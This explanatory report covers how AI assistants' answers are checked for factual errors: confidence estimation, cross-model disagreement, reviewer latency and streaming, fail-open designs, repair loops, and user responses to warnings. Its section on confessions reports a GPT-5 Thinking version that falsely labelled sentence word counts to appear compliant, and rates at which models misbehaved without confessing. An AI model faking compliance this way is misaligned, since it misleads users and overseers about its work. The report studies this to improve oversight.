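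Perplexity may also work less well on full sentences than on the short answers in MMLU and TriviaQA. Suppose the verifier gives 29 of a sentence's 30 tokens a 90% chance each and gives the other, a wrong figure, a 2% chance. The sentence's perplexity is 1.26, compared with 1.11 if the figure were right and also had a 90% chance, because perplexity averages over all 30 tokens. An unusual but correct phrase could raise the score just as much. A reviewer would do better to score each claim or figure separately.

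Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the meaning of whole answers instead. Their disagreement score is:

disagreement = (average similarity among the generator's own answers) − (average similarity between its answers and other models' answers)

One method adds disagreement between models to a measure of how much the generator's own answers vary. On all ten main tasks, taking two answers per question from each of five models gave a better average AUROC than taking ten from one model. The largest gain was 15 points, on questions that require combining several facts. Disagreement between models was most informative when the generator's own answers were most consistent, which is when repeated answers from the generator alone fail as a check. It was least useful for tasks such as summarising,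 where good answers can differ.

Most of the models in that study had 7–9 billion parameters. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two larger models on SimpleQA, where adding disagreement raised the AUROC from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those two date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the benefit for the strongest models of late 2026 is unknown.

Strong models can also agree on a confident mistake. In a small exploratory test, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

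| Claude model | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong option | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

The result for Opus could be chance. On these shared errors, agreement among repeated answers averaged about 85% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for the Claude models, so neither repeating the question nor asking a second model would have raised much doubt. The counts are very small, and faulty answer keys may explain some of the matches, but the pattern is consistent with the larger studies of shared errors.

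### Learning from a model's record

A reviewer can also learn from past answers how often a generator is right about a given kind of question. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model can predict its own accuracy better than another model can. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether each of the two would answer correctly. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own results. When they could also see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

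Xiao and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the right and wrong answers of eight models. When it estimated the accuracy of Qwen3-32B's answers on MMLU, its ECE was 2.9 points, compared with 7.3 for Qwen3-32B's own probabilities, even though Qwen3-32B was not among the eight. The small model was less well calibrated on new kinds of question, but adjusting its scores with 5% of the new dataset lowered its ECE to match that of a model trained on that dataset. An operator that audits delivered answers already has the labels for this adjustment.

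The generator may still have some information that an outside model lacks. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal states to predict whether a model's answers were correct. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states were better predictors than another model's states. There was no such advantage in mathematics. A reviewer that receives only the draft's text can't use this information.

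### Making the tone match

Once a product has an estimate of reliability, it can rewrite the answer to match. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a way to do this without retraining the generator. Suppose the assistant answers the power bank question 20 times and gives the limit as 200 watt-hours in 16 of them, for a starting confidence of 80%. The system corrects that figure using answers whose accuracy is known:

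corrected confidence = σ(w × logit(starting confidence) + b)

Here logit(p) is log(p/(1−p)), σ converts the result back to a probability, and w and b are numbers fitted to the known answers. If the corrected confidence is 60%, the system looks up phrases that convey about 60%, and a model might rewrite "The limit is 200 watt-hours" as "I think the limit is 200 watt-hours". This gives the traveller a reason to check the figure, which is still wrong.

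Yeh and colleagues tested the method with five open models on three sets of questions. When the starting confidence came from repeated answers, as in this example, rewriting cut the calibration error by 45–59%. Across the signals they tried, the method also worked better than telling the generator to hedge.

However, the language models that judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded had also scored the phrases in the lookup table. Yeh and colleagues checked the models' judgments against human ratings, but real readers might still interpret the rewrites differently. Generating 20 answers to every question would also be costly in a live product.

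Other researchers train the generator to choose better wording itself. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method that made the model's hedges better match its confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports more varied and natural phrasing than that method produced.

Yona and colleagues also want wording to reflect the model's own uncertainty. They argue that this is achievable because it doesn't require access to the correct answer. But it wouldn't prevent confident mistakes, since a generator that consistently answers 200 would still state it without hedging.

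Too much hedging makes answers worse. If every sentence contains "may", the word no longer shows which claims are doubtful. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested an instruction to use words such as "may" and "might" instead of stating facts directly, and response scores fell by 26–27% for both a Llama and a Qwen model. In the power bank example, "power banks may need to go in your cabin bag" could lead a traveller to ignore a safety rule. A reviewer therefore needs to flag excessive hedging as well as overconfidence.

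### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes an answer and then a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, and the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

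In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A version of GPT-5 Thinking labelled its sentences with word counts to make them appear to comply. It then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

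Factual errors are a difficult case for this method. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed faults occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. A model that has learned the wrong baggage limit, for example, has no basis for confessing an error when it repeats that limit. Yona and colleagues argue that training models to confess deliberate violations does not carry over to hallucinations. Some of OpenAI's tests were meant to induce hallucinations, but an average over several kinds of misbehaviour doesn't show how well the method handles hallucinations.

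Confessions look more promising when the generator has some sign that it is guessing, as with the promise about the traveller's airline. The section on uncertainties could reveal that the generator lacked information about which airline it was, which a second model might not infer from a confident draft. But OpenAI tested confessions only on a small scale, and presents them mainly as a way to monitor and diagnose models, not as a check that every answer must pass before delivery.

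## How long does the check take?

Published checking times range from under a tenth of a second to several minutes. They come from developers' own tests and research benchmarks, not from live products. The reviewer's speed is only part of the delay, because most assistants *stream* their answers, showing text as the model writes it, and an inline check holds back words the user could already be reading.

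### Why does an inline check conflict with streaming?

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software lets developers run checks around a model. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a timing test of 20 requests to GPT-4o. The first text appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it, but the streamed text went out before it was checked.

Let G be the time the generator needs for the whole answer, t the time until its first words would normally appear, and R the time the review takes. If the product holds everything back until the review ends:

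extra wait for the first words = (G − t) + R

Suppose the generator starts writing after half a second and finishes after ten, and the reviewer then takes 0.08 seconds. If the product holds the answer until the check is done, the user waits 9.58 seconds longer for the first words, and 9.5 of those seconds are spent waiting for the generator to finish. vLLM calls HaluGate's delay negligible next to the 5–30 seconds that a model typically needs to write an answer. That is fair for a product that already waits for the full answer, but a product that streams would show its first words later even if the check took no time.

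OpenAI's developer tools, which include its grounding check, hold back the whole answer by default until the checks finish. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, developers can instead stream the answer while the checks run, but bad content may appear briefly before a check stops it.

The delay from checking a user's request is easier to hide than the delay from checking a draft answer, which can't start until the draft is written. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison of safety classifiers, points out that a product can often run request checks before or alongside the main model. HaluGate's request classifier could work this way because it needs only the question.

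### Releasing the answer in checked pieces

A compromise is to check the answer in pieces and show each piece once it passes. In NeMo Guardrails, a piece is 200 tokens by default, and the reviewer also receives the last 50 tokens of the previous piece for context. However, NeMo Guardrails sends each piece to the user before checking it unless the developer changes the default setting, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*.

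How much this helps depends on the reviewer's speed. Take a generator that writes a 600-token answer in 12 seconds, and assume that it keeps writing while the reviewer checks the pieces one at a time:

| Design | First text, 0.2-second reviewer | Last text, 0.2-second reviewer | First text, 7-second reviewer | Last text, 7-second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the whole answer | 12.2 s | 12.2 s | 19 s | 19 s |
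| Check each 200-token piece, then show it | 4.2 s | 12.2 s | 11 s | 25 s |
| Show everything at once, check at the end | under 1 s | 12 s | under 1 s | 12 s |

With the fast reviewer, the user starts reading eight seconds sooner and finishes no later. The slow reviewer takes longer to check a piece than the generator takes to write one, so pieces queue up and the end of the answer arrives six seconds later than if the product had held back the whole answer. Checking several pieces at once would remove the queue.

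Checking an answer in pieces saves no time on short answers. The traveller's power bank answer is well under 200 tokens, so the reviewer would check it as a single piece. In long answers, the reviewer no longer has most of the earlier text when it checks a later piece, and the product can't take back what it has already shown. If the first piece gives the limit as 200 watt-hours and the third gives it as 160, the user will have seen the first figure before the conflict is found.

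Microsoft's filter for harmful content also releases text in checked pieces by default. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes the effect as text arriving slowly and "in big chunks". It suggests switching to Microsoft's asynchronous filter, which shows the text first and checks it afterwards.

### Can a monitor catch an error as it appears?

Checking smaller pieces would shorten the wait, and the smallest piece is a single token. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how quickly a token-by-token monitor reacts after a model starts writing something its source doesn't support. The test used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, 943 of which contained such a passage.

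When set to allow one false alarm per 100 error-free tokens, the quickest monitors raised the alarm 11–13 tokens after the error began, which is less than a sentence. However, they caught only 24–30% of the errors. Because the answers were about 120 tokens long, this setting also produces roughly one false alarm per error-free answer, which is too many for any product.

A classical result in statistics gives the shortest average delay that any monitor can achieve:

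minimum delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of sound tokens between false alarms, and D measures how strongly the monitor's signals differ between sound and unsupported text. Itkin estimated D at 3.5, which gives a theoretical minimum delay of 1.3 tokens when γ is 100. The monitors were therefore about nine times slower than that. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the monitor's score, which captured less than a quarter of the difference in the signals, and found that adding more signals didn't help.

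*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) simplifies the task by flagging only invented names and other entities. A monitor can check a name as soon as it appears, but it usually has to wait until the end of the sentence to check a full claim. This approach can miss errors that don't involve an invented entity.

### Showing the answer before the verdict

If the check runs after delivery, it adds no delay, but the user may read and act on an error before the warning arrives. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the asynchronous filter sends its warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The power bank answer has about 220 characters, so the traveller could see all of it before the warning arrives. Microsoft advises developers to have their apps redact the offending text or show the user a notice.

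Portkey's software, which passes requests between apps and models, waits even longer. It collects the full answer, runs the checks after the stream ends and sends the results as an extra message, according to Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions*. It doesn't retry or block a streamed answer, so any error stays in the answer if the app ignores the extra message.

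OpenAI uses delayed review in its own products, though for harmful content rather than factual error. Its Safety Reasoner, a model that judges text against a written policy, would take too much time and computation to run on everything. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on two related open models, smaller, faster classifiers select which content the Safety Reasoner assesses, and it sometimes runs asynchronously, so the user gets a quick reply and OpenAI can still intervene if the review finds a problem.

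This approach works only partly for factual errors. Interrupting a stream of dangerous instructions can keep the user from getting the rest, but one short phrase is enough to give the user a wrong baggage limit. At a typical reading speed of about four words a second, the traveller needs about 11 seconds to read the power bank answer. A correction after 7 seconds might arrive in time, but by 43 seconds the traveller might have closed the app. A late correction is much less of a problem for a long research report, which the user will probably study for several minutes.

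### Measured times

The newest measurements, from October 2026, are for small, fast checks. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), a language model read the source, the question and the finished answer without writing anything. A simple classifier then used the model's internal states to estimate the chance that the answer contained something unsupported. Reading is quick because the model processes all the text in one pass, whereas it writes one token at a time.

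The table compares their times with those of LettuceDetect, HaluGate and OpenAI's grounding check.

| Check | Task | Hardware or service | Typical time | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, two sizes | Mark unsupported passages in RAGTruth answers | A100 graphics processor | 53–81 ms (mean) | Not reported |
| Grounding Probes, four model sizes | Score the same answers | A100 graphics processor | 60–198 ms (mean) | Not reported |
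| HaluGate | Compare an answer with tool results | Ordinary processor (CPU) | 76 ms (median) | 162 ms (99th percentile) |
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1-mini | Check a statement against company filings | OpenAI's service, with file search | 7.1 s (median) | 43 s (95th percentile) |
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1 | Same | Same | 7.1 s (median) | 33 s (95th percentile) |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-mini | Same | Same | 23 s (median) | 59 s (95th percentile) |
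| OpenAI, gpt-5 | Same | Same | 34 s (median) | 526 s (95th percentile) |

These figures show the scale of the differences, but they don't rank the checks fairly. *HALT* (2026), a paper on another detector, compares the amount of work instead of giving times, because differences in hardware and serving software can make time comparisons misleading. One well-known method, for example, needs 20 extra answers from the generator before it can give any signal.

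OpenAI's slow cases matter as much as its medians. With gpt-5 and a 3-megabyte document collection, one check in 20 took almost nine minutes or longer. That threshold fell to 76 seconds when OpenAI enlarged the collection to 11 megabytes, then rose to 645 seconds at 105 megabytes. If each of the 300 test statements was one request, the 95th percentile depends on only the 15 slowest, so a few stalled requests could explain the swings. The medians were steadier. For gpt-4.1-mini, the median stayed around 7 seconds for every collection, while for gpt-5-mini it rose from 19 seconds with the smallest collection to 37 with the largest.

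Leaving out the reviewer's written reasoning cut the median time by 40% on average, and by 18–67% depending on the model. OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy and recommends this setting for live products. The check then returns only a flag and a confidence score, not the statements that triggered the flag, so a model that has to rewrite the draft must find the error itself. It is unclear whether the times in the table include the written reasoning.

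HaluGate's median total time of 76 milliseconds and 99th percentile of 162 are exactly the sums of the figures for its four steps, so vLLM may have added them up instead of timing the whole check. One answer is unlikely to be among the slowest 1% at every step, so the true 99th percentile is probably lower. Detection takes longer with longer sources, about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 for 16,000.

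For comparison, NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that adding safety and topic checks raised the average response time from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds across 215 conversations with Llama 3.1 70B. None of the added checks tested for factual error.

### What does the fast check leave out?

OpenAI's default model takes about 90 times as long as HaluGate, but it also searches a collection of documents and has a general language model judge the statement.

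HaluGate checks an answer only against tool results. When there are none, it takes about 12 milliseconds because it skips the check and labels the answer "unverified". The label helps the user only if the app displays it.

The other fast checks in the table have the same restriction. Rathmayr and colleagues' method needs the source text, and none of their test inputs came close to its 4,096-token input limit. It also performed poorly where errors were rare. On answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contained an error, its F1 was only 0.40 at the default threshold.

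Neither HaluGate nor OpenAI's check searches the web. ElementCheck does, and it averages 21 searches and 26 model calls per answer. If each step took half a second and they ran one after another, the check would take about 24 seconds.

### A fast filter in front of a slow reviewer

An operator can combine the two speeds by letting a fast filter choose which answers the slow reviewer checks, as DoorDash did to save time and money. Suppose the filter takes 12 milliseconds and sends 10% of answers to a reviewer that takes 7 seconds:

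average delay = 0.012 + 0.10 × 7 ≈ 0.71 seconds

Hardly any user waits for the average time. Nine in ten wait 12 milliseconds, too short to notice, and one in ten waits just over 7 seconds. If the reviewer's times vary as much as those of OpenAI's default model, one user in 200 waits more than 43 seconds. An operator should look at the slowest cases as well as the average, especially since the filter may repeatedly send the same kind of question, and so the same users, to the slow reviewer.

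The larger problem is that, as with DoorDash's check, the misses from the two stages add up. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 answers are bad, and that the filter sends the reviewer 100 answers, including 35 of the bad ones. If the reviewer catches 95% of those 35, it finds about 33, so the two stages together miss roughly a third of the bad answers. A perfect reviewer would lower the miss rate only to 30%, because the other 15 bad answers never reach it. If the reviewer checked everything, it would miss two or three of the 50, but every user would wait 7 seconds.

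The operator can catch more errors by setting the filter to flag more answers. Sending 30% of answers to the reviewer would delay those answers and raise the average delay across all answers to 2.1 seconds. Many false alarms are acceptable because the reviewer can dismiss them.

In published tests, such routing reduced accuracy. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a system that sent 40% of answers to an entailment model that uses little compute and the rest to methods that compare several generated answers. This cut average compute by a factor of about 1.7, but AUROC fell from 69% to 63%.

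Rathmayr and colleagues tried using their own classifier only on answers that LettuceDetect was unsure about. This improved the ranking of answers, but F1 fell by 0.026–0.042 even at the best cut-off, because no single cut-off suited the scores from both checks. Averaging both scores for every answer worked better, with an AUROC of 92% against 86% for LettuceDetect alone. Running both checks at the same time on separate processors took about a third longer than running the slower one alone, or roughly a quarter of a second with their largest model, so there is little reason to skip either.

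vLLM reports that about 35% of requests in live use are non-factual, and that skipping them makes detection 72% more efficient. Skipping 35% of requests could save that much work only if those requests took far more work to check than the rest.

### Time limits and failing open

With waits as long as OpenAI's slowest cases, an operator of a live service will probably set a time limit. If the system fails open, every answer that reaches the limit goes out unchecked. Let u be the share of answers that reach it and m the reviewer's miss rate on the answers it finishes:

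overall miss rate = u + (1 − u) × m

With the earlier miss rate of 30% and the response times of OpenAI's default model, a 43-second time limit on the check would raise the overall miss rate only to 33.5%. A 7-second limit would raise it to 65%, because half of the answers would go through unchecked. These figures assume that bad answers take no longer to check than good ones. Long answers with many claims probably take longer to check and contain more errors. If so, the real miss rate would be higher.

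Microsoft tells developers that its filter for harmful content fails open, so a request still goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response carries the usual success code, and only an error message inside it shows that the filter didn't run.

OpenAI's grounding check treats malformed reviewer output as "not flagged", but it records an error message with the result. If a check can't run at all, for example because the developer has misspelled the model's name, OpenAI treats it by default as having found no problem. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it protects the service rather than the user. A strict mode raises an error instead, and the developer's program has to determine what to show.

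The alternative is to *fail closed*, which means withholding any answer the reviewer hasn't approved. If the reviewer failed for an hour, the assistant couldn't deliver any answers during that hour. That may be right for advice about drug doses, but it is hard to justify for questions about luggage, where the product could deliver the answer with a note that it hasn't been checked.

Whichever rule operators choose, they need to record unchecked answers separately from approved ones. Otherwise, a misspelled model name could switch off the check for weeks while the logs suggested that it was running and finding no errors.

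## What should happen when the reviewer objects?

A flag means only that the draft may be wrong, so developers still have to decide what the user gets. Most of the evidence on repairing flagged answers comes from mathematics benchmarks, while the evidence on how people react to warnings comes from experiments, some of them small.

Take someone who asks a health assistant how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in 24 hours. The usual limit is eight. If the draft gives ten, the reviewer should object, but a reviewer with a wrong belief about the limit might also object to a draft that gives eight. The product receives the same flag either way, so its response has to work in both cases:

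| Response | If the draft gave ten (wrong) | If the draft gave eight (right) | Error it risks adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | The user never sees the wrong limit | The user gets no limit and may guess | A missing right answer |
| Ask the generator to try again | It may correct the figure or repeat it | It may abandon the right figure | A new mistake by the generator |
| Let the reviewer rewrite it | The reviewer corrects it, if it knows the limit | The reviewer puts in its own wrong figure | The reviewer's mistake, which nothing else checks |
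| Show it with a warning | The user may ignore the warning and take ten | The user may doubt the right limit | Misplaced trust or misplaced doubt |
| Send it to a person | A pharmacist corrects it, unless the draft sways them | The pharmacist confirms it after a wait | Delay, or a human error that the draft encouraged |

### Withholding answers costs yield

Withholding never adds a false statement, but it removes right answers along with wrong ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, withholding the 130 flagged answers raises accuracy among the delivered ones from 95% to 98.3%. It also lowers *yield*, the share of cases that still receive an answer, to 87%, and users receive 855 right answers instead of 950.

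InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes the same pattern in a November 2026 benchmark of six reliability layers, which are checks applied to a model's output. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy.

In an invented example, a system extracts 100 records and gets 90 right. It then repeats each extraction twice and keeps a record only if all three versions match. This removes 15 records, seven wrong and eight right. Accuracy among the remaining 85 rises to 96%, but the check has not corrected any records, and the number of right ones has dropped from 90 to 82. Three wrong records remain because the model made the same mistake all three times. A majority vote could correct a record if the first version was wrong and the other two were right, but that depends on the model usually getting that record right.

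InfoQ also found that the first extraction limits the yield of the whole system. If that step misses 20 of 100 records, later checks never receive them, so yield can't exceed 80%.

InfoQ advises tracking yield as well as accuracy, and replacing generation with fixed lookups where possible, because deterministic checks beat paid models in the benchmark. For the paracetamol question, a program could copy the limit from the product's label instead of having a model write it. That works only for questions whose answers are in a known table, and the program still has to pick the right entry, since a child's limit is lower than an adult's.

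Low yield is more acceptable in some settings than in others. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, suggest that voting systems may suit healthcare and data annotation, where certainty matters and not every question needs an automated answer. An operator can make the trade-off explicit. Let p be the chance that a flagged answer is bad, H the harm from delivering a bad one and L the loss from withholding a good one. Withholding is better than delivering if:

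p × H > (1 − p) × L

In the example p is 27%, so withholding makes sense if a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as withholding a right one. A wrong dose probably exceeds that threshold easily, while a wrong restaurant recommendation probably falls below it.

### Trying again and rewriting

A second attempt keeps yield at 100%, but it can damage answers that were already right. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) reports paired results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Revision fixed 27 wrong answers and broke 31 right ones, so the number of correct answers fell from 1,220 to 1,216. Many of the model's reasoning traces were cut off by a length limit, so it might do better with a higher limit. For another model, OLMo-3-7B, the rule for accepting revisions kept the original answer every time there was a choice, and the score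 stayed at 533.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem over several rounds. When a model checked its own answer once per round, it made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct, because it couldn't reliably recognise when an answer was already correct and kept changing it.

Outside feedback seems to help, as it did in Tanveer's olympiad test. In *Trust as a Trajectory Property*, Yu (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 88% to 56% when models criticised their own work and recovered to 90% when a different model criticised it.

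Retrying only the flagged answers also limits how many sound answers are broken. If Phi's rates applied to the 130 flagged drafts in the example, a retry would fix about ten of the 35 bad ones and break two or three of the 95 sound ones. Bad answers would fall from 50 to about 43 in 1,000, or 4.3%. Withholding the flagged drafts would lower the rate to 1.7% of the answers shown, but leave 130 people without an answer.

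When the reviewer writes the replacement itself, as in Microsoft's Critique, its own factual errors can go straight to the user. A narrower design uses the reviewer's verdict only to choose among existing answers. Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), a small company's test, had five small models answer each question and cite passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged whether each passage supported the answer, and a fixed rule could use those judgments to replace the most common answer with another. The method corrected 91 answers and introduced 12 new mistakes, but it failed a safety test.

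### When should repair stop?

Many systems repeat the cycle, with the reviewer checking each repair and asking for another if it still objects. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop*, give a rule for ending it. Let b be the chance that the current answer is right, α the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and β the chance that it breaks a right one. The expected change in accuracy from one more repair is:

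gain = (1 − b) × α − b × β

The gain reaches zero when b, the system's confidence in the answer, equals α / (α + β), so the system should stop once b passes that point. The reviewer's error rates don't appear in this cut-off, but they matter because the system has to estimate b from the reviewer's verdicts.

The cut-off varies widely. In Wu and colleagues' favourable setting, repairs fixed 42% of wrong answers and broke 2% of right ones, for a cut-off of 95%. In a stress test with the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, repairs fixed 32% and broke 79%, and the cut-off fell to 29%. Phi's results also fit the rule. Its revisions fixed 27% of wrong answers and broke 2.5% of right ones, for a cut-off of 91.5%. Phi was already right 92.5% of the time, so the formula predicts a small loss.

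The stress test was deliberately harsh, because Wu and colleagues gave the repairing model an altered copy of each question. Its break rate is therefore no guide to ordinary products, although a repairer that works from an outdated document or half of a conversation could fail in a similar way. The table shows the share of right answers at the end:

| Policy | Favourable setting | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
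| No repair | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Always repair five times | 87.5% | 11.6% |
| Stop when the estimated gain is zero or less | 84.5% | 72.2% |
| Replace an answer only if the new one gets at least five more votes out of eight | 81.0% | 74.2% |

Making a fixed number of repairs is the best policy in one column but does very badly in the other. In the stress test, the stopping rule did slightly better than no repair, but that difference could be chance, so its main benefit there was avoiding harm.

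The stopping rule, however, cut accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3% when the reviewer was Llama-3-8B, which could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The voting margin in the last row of the table kept accuracy at 79.3%. An operator that hasn't tested its reviewer on labelled answers should therefore prefer the margin, or skip repair.

More rounds also take more time, since Wu and colleagues asked for eight verdicts in each round. Yu found that a combined measure of stability peaked after two rounds of checking with real models.

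### A repair that broke a correct answer

One problem from the stress test involved a charge for every 10 minutes of a 150-minute period. The model correctly counted 15 intervals and arrived at $75. The reviewer accepted the answer in only four of its eight verdicts, short of a majority, so the system requested a repair.

The repairer's altered copy of the question had 17 minutes instead of 10. The repairer worked competently from that figure and changed the answer from the correct one to $40. The reviewer had the original question and should have rejected the change, but six of its eight verdicts accepted it. This was a higher approval than the reviewer had given the correct answer, and the system delivered $40.

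The stopping rule would not have prevented this repair. In the stress test, 70% of first answers were right, and the reviewer accepted right answers in about 82% of verdicts and wrong ones in 36%. Four acceptances out of eight are therefore more likely for a wrong answer than for a right one. If the verdicts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 27% chance that $75 was right. This is just under the 29% cut-off, so the stopping rule calls for a repair. With five acceptances out of eight, the chance would have been 75% and the loop would have ended. After the repair, the same calculation gives $40 an 81% chance of being right.

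The voting margin would have kept the answer of $75, because $40 gained only two votes. But the margin is so strict that, with eight votes in total, no repair can replace an answer that starts with four or more.

In the stress test, repairs turned a right answer into a wrong one at some point in 55% of problems, and the reviewer accepted 24% of those damaging repairs by majority vote. An operator that measures success by how many answers eventually pass review would count each accepted repair as an improvement.

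### Sending the answer to a person

A pharmacist who knows the paracetamol limit can settle the question for good, and sending the answer to an expert like this is often the best response for medical or financial advice. It is also expensive. In the example, staff would receive 130 of every 1,000 answers, 95 of them sound. Checking all 130 at four minutes each would take almost nine hours.

People can also adopt the errors they are supposed to catch. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six fictitious cases with optional help from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions for one group. About 70% of the physicians consulted GPT-4o, and the group offered flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

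The physicians received no warning from a second model, so an explicit objection might have made them more careful. But the trial is a good reason to have the human reviewer answer the question before seeing the draft, at least when the stakes are high. A reviewer who first reads "up to ten" in the draft may look for reasons ten could be right.

### Do warnings make people check?

General warnings seem to do little. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) concluded from a randomised trial on clinical decision-making that such warnings fail (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). In *But it sounded confident*, a study of AI medical advice, disclaimers modestly affected people's willingness to seek a second opinion, and the effect depended heavily on the scenario.

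That study also raises doubts about products that soften the wording of uncertain answers, because participants generally rated the chatbot as confident whether its phrasing was confident or tentative. Changing "the limit is ten tablets" to "the limit is probably ten tablets" may improve calibration on a benchmark without changing how many someone takes.

Telling people to be suspicious doesn't reliably help either. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice. The instruction helped in only one experiment, and overall it made no difference, with a slight tendency towards worse performance.

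One reason may be that people don't always act on a problem they notice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a study of 77 people who used a model for quizzes, summaries and trip planning, with plausible misinformation planted in its answers. Those who relied on the model too much tended to copy whole paragraphs, and sometimes accepted misinformation even after hesitating over it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) concludes that organisations still need audit trails, review processes and a way to refer high-stakes advice to a person.

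This evidence doesn't justify removing warnings, because a weak safeguard can still be better than none, particularly when it is free. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who expects people to worry less about false medical advice once disclaimers disappear.

A reviewer can give a specific warning, such as "The label on this medicine gives a limit of eight tablets, not ten." This may work better than a standing disclaimer because the user learns what to check and where. But a specific warning does more damage when it is wrong. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* reports on an older experiment with 2,159 people, which showed that a model's fact-checks can make people distrust true information.

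### What a "checked" mark does

Marking answers that passed review has the opposite risk, since users may stop checking them. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), a small interview study, participants trusted an AI tool more when it offered sources, a double check and a comparison feature. One participant said the comparison feature increased their trust even if the double check had no result. This suggests that a product that still shows answers when the review fails to run should leave the mark off those answers.

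More trust is useful only if the answers are reliable. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied people using an automatic fact-checker on data-driven articles. Most let the tool check first and then made the final decision themselves. On misleading claims, the tool matched the researchers' verdict 12 times out of 29, and the participants matched it 15 times. Most of the other verdicts wrongly marked the claim as verified. Participants with less data literacy were more willing to leave the decision to the tool.

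*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers. When an answer combined information from several places, people who had a language model's help accepted it more often, possibly to avoid the effort of checking. The paper connects this to older research which found that automating the search for information often helps people, while automating the decision makes them complacent. A product that applied these findings would show the sentence from the medicine's label beside the answer, rather than a tick.

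None of these experiments tested a plain "checked" mark on a chatbot's answers, but it is possible to calculate how much complacency would cancel out the reviewer's benefit. Let c be the share of bad answers that users catch without a reviewer, c′ the share they catch among marked answers, and m the reviewer's miss rate. Users end up relying on fewer bad answers only if:

m × (1 − c′) < 1 − c

Of the 50 bad answers in the example, users who catch 40% by themselves would rely on 30. If the mark makes them stop checking, they rely on the 15 that the reviewer missed, which is still an improvement. But if shared errors raise the reviewer's miss rate to 58%, as in the earlier calculation, they rely on 29, only one fewer than without the reviewer.

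### Should users see the disagreement?

Microsoft argues that a second opinion can correct both too much trust in AI and too little. Steve Gustavson, its vice president for design and research, told GeekWire that people either accept claims they shouldn't or distrust AI so much that they miss its value. He said that a model reviewing its own work brings "the same blind spots twice", and that "we intentionally want a diversity of opinions". Model Council therefore shows users where two reports differ.

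Critique shows the user only the finished report, so any disagreement between GPT and Claude stays hidden. Gustavson thinks most people don't need to know which models they are using. That is reasonable for model names, but a user deciding how many tablets to take would benefit from knowing that one model said eight and another said ten. Seeing the conflict would give the user a specific reason to read the label, although, as with Model Council, it wouldn't show which figure is right.

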